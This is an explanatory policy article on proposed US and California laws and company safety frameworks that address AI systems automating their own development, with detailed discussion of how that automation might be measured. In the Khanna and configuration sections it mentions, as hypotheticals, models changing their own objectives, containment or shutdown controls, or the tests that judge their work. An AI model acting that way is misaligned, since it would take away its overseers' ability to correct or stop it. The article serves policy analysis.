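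According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the bill would have a center track trends in how AI systems research and develop later models. Federal pre-release evaluations would have to test directly whether a model can do AI research by itself. Evaluators could also request a developer's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no person reviewed and how the developer made those estimates.

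The request for methods matters because two companies could do the same thing and report different numbers. One might count a change as reviewed if an engineer clicked "approve", and another only if the engineer had tested the code. A regulator who knows how each company counts can at least see that the figures aren't comparable.

According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Harrigan's office stressed that participation in federal testing would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new mandates for companies, so a developer could avoid the requests by not taking part. The direct tests also take place before deployment, so they might never cover a model that a company intends to keep for its own research, even though Whitesides' office cites the gap between internal and public models as a reason for the bill.

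Still, false alarms under this bill would do little harm, and the results could help Congress choose a threshold later. Someone drafting a ban today has no official figures on how much AI development happens without human review.

### A federal ban with an approval process

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, and also models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), which relays CNBC's account of a summary Khanna provided.

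Changes to containment and shutdown controls are much easier to identify than recursive self-improvement because these controls are specific pieces of software, and a developer can record every change to them. The size of a change hardly matters, since one altered line could disable a kill switch. If a rule covered only changes made by the model, engineers could still repair or upgrade the same controls.

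Changes to a model's core objectives are harder to detect than changes to its shutdown controls, because an engineer can open the file that contains a shutdown control but nobody can reliably read objectives from a model's weights. If a model writes some of its own training data, its objectives may shift slightly without anyone intending it. A regulator would have to infer the change from the model's behaviour, and the developer might not know that it had broken the law.

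The new agency would license the training and deployment of models and regulate the chips laboratories use. Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Khanna consulted AI safety organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, and told CNBC he wants the bill to "give voice to the AI safety community".

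The approval process resembles the FDA's in that a company could propose an activity and carry it out once the agency agreed. But a device maker without a plan can still sell its existing product, while an AI developer without approval would have to stop any work that met the definition of "recursively self-improve." The developer therefore has far more at stake in how broadly that term is defined.

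### California's cap and moratorium

Two California state senators proposed different limits when the new legislative session opened on 7 December. One of them, Josh Becker, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or Senate Bill 27, with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. The bill would let companies keep using AI to build better AI, but only within limits that CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* compares to speed limits.

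The bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The office could change the limits itself, unlike the department that reviews SB 53's definitions.

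Early accounts differ on how the limits would begin. In the version just described, companies face a cap that the office adjusts. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* also reports a cap but says that any limit set by the office would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the grounds for stepping in would be that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems.

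A cap written into the statute would bind developers as soon as the statute took effect. If the cap depended on a finding, officials would first have to gather evidence and survive any legal challenge. A statute could also set an initial cap and require findings for any later change.

Developers would publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify, on how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would have no separate category for recursive self-improvement. Research and development would include experiments that people design and run as well as those that AI agents run, so a regulator enforcing the cap would need a further breakdown, which might not be verifiable.

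A cap on the share of chips used for self-improvement also lets the absolute number grow. Under a 10% cap, a company with a million chips can use 100,000 of them for self-improvement. If it buys another 500,000 to serve customers, the allowance rises to 150,000, even though its research is no safer. Quarterly reviews would let the office lower the percentage in response, and the office could also require a minimum share for risk mitigation.

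Becker expects the bill to apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but has not named them. Under such a ranking, as under other relative definitions of the frontier, whether a laboratory is covered depends partly on what its rivals do. But the ranking would exclude a student running a self-training script or a shop whose recommender system retrains nightly.

California state senator Jerry McNerney proposes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, in a package that also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A companion measure would have outside evaluators oversee AI development continuously. The evaluators would be those provided for by an earlier law, probably McNerney's SB 813, which set up a framework for independent safety assessments (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs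 McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

The San Francisco Focal describes the moratorium as a pause on "the development of" the technology. Read literally, that wording would apply earlier than a ban on models that improve themselves, because a company can spend months developing a self-improvement method before it works. It could also cover academic projects such as SEAL, a small model that learned to write its own training data, unless the bill exempted them or applied only to frontier developers.

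California may be more likely than Congress to pass an AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have both expressed support for new AI rules, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). But Newsom vetoed a major AI safety bill two years earlier, and the legislature does not begin its main work on the new bills until January.

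### Waiting before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

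The 90-day wait has more effect as development gets faster, which is an unusual advantage. Suppose a company takes six months to build each much stronger model and needs the previous model to build it. The wait lengthens that cycle to about nine months, or one and a half times as long. If automation cut the building time to one month, the cycle would take about four months with the wait, or four times as long. Even if building took almost no time, the company could complete only about four cycles a year.

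The real slowdown would be smaller, because engineers and older models could keep working during the wait. But the regulator wouldn't need to measure how fast self-improvement was going. It would need to know when a model became available, whether it was much stronger than its predecessor, and whether anyone had given it access to the company's research systems.

"Much stronger" still needs a definition. The measure has to be cumulative, like the test of "substantial" change, so a new model should be compared with the last model that completed the wait.

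Some proposals would require three to nine months of public deployment before a company could use a model for internal research. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica doubts that this would help much, because public use may never expose the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. Lorica, who considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, says short delays to complete safety testing seem reasonable.

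That is a good argument for specifying what happens during the wait. If evaluators spend the ninety days testing the model in a replica of the company's research environment, they could learn a great deal about the risks of using it in the real one. If the company leaves the model idle, the wait gives the rest of the world some time but produces no evidence.

### The objection from vagueness

Lorica's main objection is to banning recursive self-improvement without clearly defining it. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and runs training, or one that also runs the experiments and selects the best results. Without an enforceable answer, Lorica isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

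News coverage of the California bills shows how real the problem is. In two days, The San Francisco Focal explained recursive self-improvement in three ways:

- AI that improves itself without human intervention
- AI systems that build more capable successors
- AI models that build future AI models

A company's obligations could depend on which description the statute uses. If a frontier model writes most of its successor's training code and an engineer approves each change, the second and third descriptions apply, but the first arguably does not. If a large model generates the training data for a smaller and weaker one, only the third clearly applies.

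Vague wording does the most harm when the penalty is severe. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. Khanna's penalty for disabling a kill switch is fairly clear, but the one for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system is less clear, because an employee would first have to know whether the system needed authorisation.

Supporters of regulation can argue that other laws work without a precise threshold. The FDA's test for device changes, whether they "could significantly affect safety or effectiveness", is also vague, but device makers can consult the agency's guidance, ask it directly, or settle the question beforehand with a change control plan. An AI agency could offer similar help more easily to five companies than to thousands. This argument is much stronger for a licensing regime or a compute cap than for an immediate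 ban, which would take effect before the agency had any guidance to offer.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, has started a programme on governing recursive self-improvement. In the first article of its series, Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, considers which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This approach is promising because a law based on configurations could avoid relying on one disputed phrase. An inspector can establish whether an agent can start a training run, change the tests used to judge its work, or deploy a new version.

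A drafter could answer Lorica's questions by tying the trigger to a coding agent's access. If the agent proposes changes to a training pipeline but people must approve them and start every run, the developer would have no extra duty. If the agent can run experiments, choose the winners and pass them into the next model by itself, the developer would have to file a plan and accept an outside review.

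The rule would still depend on what counts as approval, as would a test based on "unsupervised" changes. The regulator would need figures on how much AI-written work people actually review, similar to those Rep. George Whitesides's office wants federal evaluators to request.

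## Measuring how much AI does of its own development

A rule that takes effect once AI does most of the work on its successors needs a way to measure that work. Researchers and companies have tested AI systems on research tasks, measured the share of a company's work that AI does, and tracked how fast the company's models improve. These methods measure different things, so a company can get a very high number from one and a modest number from another.

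### Tests on research tasks

An AI research benchmark gives an agent a self-contained problem from AI development, such as making a training script run faster, and a program scores the result. These benchmarks share the weaknesses of other capability tests, including saturation and sensitivity to scaffolding. Their scores also don't show how much of a researcher's work the agent could take over.

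METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains how to calculate a model's "time horizon":

1. People complete a set of tasks, and METR records how long each task takes them.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed.
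4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

The curve is logistic, so it falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. A simple version is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon and k is 1. It would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The same model's horizon at 80% reliability would be two hours, so a law would have to specify the success rate as well as the length. These lengths are all in human time, and the model itself may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

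The time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold each year, so the tests soon need much longer tasks, and few people can spend a month on a task just to provide a comparison. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks with far longer estimated human completion times. Estimated times are easier to dispute than measured ones, which would matter if a legal duty depended on them.

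The update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where a computer can't check the answer. For example, it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

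A time horizon based on checkable tasks could make AI research look more automated than it is. Tests of judgement cover more of the job, but they depend on the opinions of a few experts, such as METR staff assessing an evaluation. Those opinions would be an awkward basis for a company's legal duties.

### Success on real research work

OpenAI measures how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

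The mix of tasks can change the average success rate even if the agents don't improve. If researchers gave the agents equal numbers of training-run checks and inference coding tasks, the success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were checks, it would be about 66%. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may also give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down while the agents got better.

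The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company measured agents' success earlier in the year. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The tasks are more realistic than those in a benchmark, but the estimated lengths and the results both depend on another AI system, and the excluded tasks may be the ones that require the most judgement.

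Requiring tasks to be completed "unaided" also greatly changes the number of successes. Over the six months before that report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken four to eight hours. A company that counted tasks with interventions as automated would report more than twice as many successes in that range as one that excluded them.

OpenAI concluded in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. These findings are compatible because an intern can receive direction and sometimes fail. If a legal trigger relied on a label like "research intern", a regulator and a developer could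 easily disagree about whether a system met it.

### Shares of the work

Anthropic puts Claude's share of the code merged into its shared codebase at more than 80%. This figure measures authorship, so it doesn't show who had the idea for a change or who checked the result. It excludes drafts that were never merged, and it counts a change to a chart's colours the same as a change of equal length to the training algorithm.

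The AI share is also a poor guide to how much output has grown. If a company's engineers keep writing the same amount by hand, an AI share of 80% means total output has risen fivefold, and a share of 90% means tenfold. Engineers probably write less by hand than they used to, so the real increases are smaller. Even so, a rise of only ten percentage points, from 80% to 90%, may require a large increase in AI work.

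Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, looks at the amount of code instead (Kwa 2026). Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day at the end of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second quarter.

The extra code may be worth less than the old code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. Applying that ratio to Anthropic would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. People also ask AI for things they would never have written themselves. Kwa's example is METR staff redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Some researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun.

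OpenAI reports that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Measured by working time, agents did about 76% of the work. But working time is a poor measure of how much each contributes, because an agent can run for hours on a failed attempt and a researcher can save a week by quickly dropping a bad idea. Spending is also a poor measure. The median researcher's daily AI use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by the time of the November report, but this does not show that research was going four times as fast.

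Research that AI leads is even harder to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and acknowledges that the company hasn't reached it. Anthropic has also produced figures on how far AI leads research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's internal data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

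A regulator would need to know what "leads" means. Suppose a researcher chooses a question, an agent designs and runs the experiments, and the researcher decides whether the result goes into the next model. The agent may have done 95% of the work without leading the project. OpenAI sorts its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. This fits the company's statement that people still set the priorities, but it is weak evidence, because a decision that redirects a laboratory may take only a sentence.

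### What developers believe about their own speed

The simplest way to find out how much AI helps researchers is to ask them, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR assigned open-source developers some tasks on which they could use AI and others on which they couldn't. As Kwa recounts, the developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made their tasks take about 20% longer.

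That result is now mainly a warning about self-reports. METR (2026) found by February that newer models do speed developers up, but its trial method had become unreliable. Its second trial was missing some tasks on which developers expected AI to help the most, and probably some of the keenest AI users, so its estimate was likely a lower bound (METR 2026). Lower pay may have contributed, at $50 an hour compared with $150 in the first trial, but the main cause was that developers expected more from AI. A randomised trial needs people to do some of their work without AI, and fewer will agree to that as AI gets better.

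In May, METR (2026) turned to a survey, which it called a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. According to Kwa, the engineers and researchers in METR's survey estimated their own speed-up at about twofold on average. Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate, a median fourfold increase in output in March.

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Such surveys would be a poor basis for a numerical threshold, but a regulator could still use them to look for changes over time, as long as the questions stayed the same.

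### From a share to a speed-up

Even an accurate share of the work doesn't show how much faster the work goes, because the tasks that people still do can hold everything up. If AI takes over a share f of the original working time and does it s times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI takes over 80 of them and works ten times as fast. Its part now takes 8 hours. People still need 20 hours for theirs, so the project takes 28 hours and the speed-up is about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

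| Share of working time AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Ceiling if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The 40% row shows why Anthropic's code figure can't be used directly as f. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI now did 80% of that work, f would be 0.4, and they would be only 1.7 times as fast even if AI did its share instantly. The later rows show why a regulator might still worry about small increases in a share that is already high, because raising f from 95% to 99% raises the ceiling on the speedup from 20 times to 100 times.

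The formula assumes that a project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but researchers do more of whatever has become quicker. For example, they might test five versions of an idea in code instead of spending an afternoon deciding which one to try. Kwa points out that if other tasks were a strict bottleneck and coding took half of researchers' time, total code could at most double. Anthropic's code grew eightfold, or 4.4-fold after the rough correction for wordiness.

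Kwa therefore prefers a standard economic model in which researchers can partly replace one kind of work with another:

researcher speed-up = (growth in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

With eightfold growth in code and half of the time spent coding, this calculation gives √8, or about 2.8. With the corrected figure of 4.4, it gives about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 for coding agents alone. The calculation assumes the extra code was worth writing, which the number of lines doesn't measure.

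### The limit from computing power

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments, which need chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall research progress grows with the speed of labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. In the example above, where AI made the work 3.6 times as fast, overall progress would be only about twice as fast (3.6^0.55) without extra computing power. Even at the ceiling of 5, it would be 2.4 times as fast.

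In November, Cotra (2026) used a similar model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much research labour would have to speed up for overall progress to double. Better software multiplies what a developer gets from its training compute, but researchers can speed up only the software, so software progress would have to be about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to software progress, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra adds that researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, and suggests that the necessary speed-up may by now be about tenfold.

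Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. I would give this agreement little weight because developers have judged their own speed badly before. Greenblatt's rule requires a speed-up of only about 3.5 times for the same doubling, so the difference between 3.5 and 10 comes largely from the choice of model.

Either way, research labour can be heavily automated before the pace of progress doubles. Kwa thinks a 3.5-fold speed-up would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. A trigger based on automation would therefore fire earlier than one based on a doubled pace. It could also fire at a company where a shortage of chips left the automated researchers idle most of the time.

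Growth in computing power causes the opposite problem. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's rule, that growth multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year with no help from AI. A regulator who saw progress speed up would have to find out how much hardware the company had added before attributing the change to automation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined the pace of progress from inside Anthropic. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that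 METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives the main results:

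| Analysis of the index | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, best estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure is lower when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

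METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, this means AI contributed 80% of the increase in the pace of progress. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

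The 80% figure is a judgement that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. A regulator would still want to see it, especially the estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which could help show whether chips or people were holding research back.

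The assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up in labour, because the simple formula then requires AI to take over at least 90% of the working time. Both could be true if the most important parts take little of that time, or if AI makes people much faster at them without working alone.

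The findings matter for company policies that use the pace of progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Public models and internal ones

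Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, had shown no such speed-up in its August 2026 data. In September it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Part of the difference may come from the models each group could see. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the company's unreleased models makes this argument much harder to defend. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. An index of public models could therefore fail to show an acceleration while it is happening.

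Epoch's later results look more like METR's. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. Epoch noted that this beat the earlier trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score about a week later. The new scores make a speed-up more plausible, but two models released within days of each other can't establish a new trend.

A faster pace also doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted different curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A trigger based only on pace might have fired because of this change, whether or not AI systems had done any of the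 research behind it. A rule about self-improvement therefore needs evidence of what AI contributed as well as how fast capabilities improved.

### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year, and one day the rate doubles:

| Time since the rate doubled | Rise at the old rate | Rise at the doubled rate | Extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
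| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 12 months | 14 | 28 | 14 |

After three months, the index is only 3.5 points higher than it would otherwise have been, which is about as much as individual models differ from the trend. By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, scored only 1.0 above it. A regulator who looked at only one of these models might have concluded that progress had more than doubled or that it had barely changed, depending on the model.

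The November record is just as ambiguous. Fable 5.2 came out a little over nine weeks after GPT-6 Astra and scored five points higher. In that time, the old rate would have added about 2.6 points and a doubled rate about 5.1, so the gain fits a doubled rate almost exactly. But if Astra had happened to score two points higher, the gain would have been three points and the old rate would have fitted better.

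More data helps only slowly. METR had about a year of scores since October 2025, including some for unreleased models, and its 95% interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If a law imposed duties at twice the historical rate, neither the regulator nor Anthropic could use that interval to prove its case. As with dangerous capabilities, the result would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

The delay would matter most if progress kept accelerating. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds. Taking six months to confirm a doubling would then use up half of that time. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The extrapolation could fail if a shortage of chips starts to delay experiments.

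A regulator could get an earlier answer by collecting monthly scores for internal models, including versions still in training, so that one unusually good or bad model mattered less. It could also require more frequent reporting once the estimated rate reached 1.5 times the old one.

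## What company safety frameworks trigger on

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use the automation of AI research as a trigger in their frontier safety frameworks. Their triggers depend on how much of the research AI could take over or how much it speeds up progress, not on whether a model can change its own weights.

These triggers cover very different systems from those a literal self-modification rule would cover. SEAL, the small model that wrote its own training data, and the Darwin Gödel Machine would both fall far below every threshold. A frontier model that did most of the work on its successor could reach all of them even if its own weights never changed. OpenAI calls its category "AI Self-improvement" but defines it as the ability to accelerate AI research, which includes raising the system's own capability.

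### Anthropic's two conditions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for automated research has two conditions, and meeting either is enough.

One condition is that Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If these employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion would meet the condition. The price of running a model tends to fall, so models that would need $8 billion might meet the condition a year later without getting any better.

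The substitution condition is hard to meet because it requires models to replace every researcher. If models took over 95% of the researchers' working time and did that work ten times as fast, research would go almost seven times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The models would still not meet the condition, because people would be doing the other 5%.

The other condition could catch such models because it concerns the pace of progress. It applies if both of these are true:

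- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without significant help from AI. The comparison rate must have lasted for at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

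Establishing the cause requires only a plausible link to automation, but outsiders would find it much harder to establish that the rate had doubled.

### Why a ninefold gain becomes 81-fold

Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example. In a normal year, a developer might triple both the compute it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold gain in "effective" scale. At double the rate, it would make two such years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the ninefold gain to 18-fold would equal only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

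If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, so AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic work, which is the part researchers control.

Anthropic added this explanation because people had read its earlier wording in two ways. The February 2026 version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which, according to Anthropic's log of policy updates, could have meant doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company meant capabilities. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, doubling the speed of research labour speeds up overall progress by only about 46%, so a trigger based on productivity would be met much earlier.

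The July version also settled what to do if AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose progress on some index would have fallen from 14 points a year to 7 because the easy ideas had run out, but AI keeps it at 14. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. The company argues that the trend might continue, with the slowdown from other causes still canceling out the help from AI.

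That makes sense for a trigger aimed at runaway acceleration. It would suit a regulator worried about people losing control of the research less well, because AI would already be responsible for half of the progress in this example.

Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company published three wordings of it in under five months, and a legislature could hardly revise a statutory threshold that quickly.

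### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stricter security controls. The High level serves as an early warning, because OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches the Critical level.

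Critical means that a model can recursively self-improve, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The framework has a leading indicator, meant to give advance notice, and a lagging one, which shows up in results:

- **Leading:** the model is a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- **Lagging:** the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

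OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a model generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. As with cybersecurity, the company must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team. If it means every team, the level is close to Anthropic's substitution condition, but with a stricter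 limit on cost.

Other large developers have been less consistent, as three frameworks from February 2025 show. Amazon's had a threshold for automated AI research, and Microsoft's covered such research as part of a broader category of autonomy. Meta's dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and had no trigger for AI research.

| Trigger | Quantity | Baseline | Cutoff | Who decides | What follows |
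|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Research work that models could do | Anthropic's own research staff | All of it, within five times the cost | Anthropic | Planned safeguards and reports; delay only in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress in AI capabilities | Expected rate and fastest past rate without much AI help | Double both | Anthropic | The same |
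| OpenAI, High | Help to researchers | Researchers' work in 2024 | A mid-career engineer for each | OpenAI | Stricter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability, or time per model generation | Human scientists, or progress in 2024 | Superhuman, or a fifth of the time for several months | OpenAI | Halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress in AI development | 2020–2024 | Substantially faster, such as double | Google DeepMind | Stronger security and a safety review |
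| Google DeepMind, automation | Work of an AI research team | Google's own teams | All of it, at comparable cost | Google DeepMind | Stronger security and a safety review |

A company can cross one of the three thresholds for pace without crossing the others. Suppose its capability index rose by an average of 10 points a year in 2020–2024 and by 14 in 2024, its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the index now rises by 24 points a year, the company has crossed Google DeepMind's example cutoff of 20, but not Anthropic's cutoff of 28 or the 70 that OpenAI's lagging indicator would require.

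The triggers also differ in how early they can apply. Anthropic's substitution condition and Google DeepMind's automation level depend on what a model could do, so a company could in principle apply them before it hands the work to the model. Google DeepMind's acceleration level and OpenAI's lagging indicator apply only after progress has sped up. Anthropic's acceleration condition can also rest on a forecast, which gives the company more time but makes the decision easier to dispute.

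### How OpenAI has rated its models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rates all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. The company used these tests:

- finding the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- making a small language model train faster on a single chip
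- improving an open model's benchmark score within five hours
- solving 72 machine-learning problems in the style of online competitions

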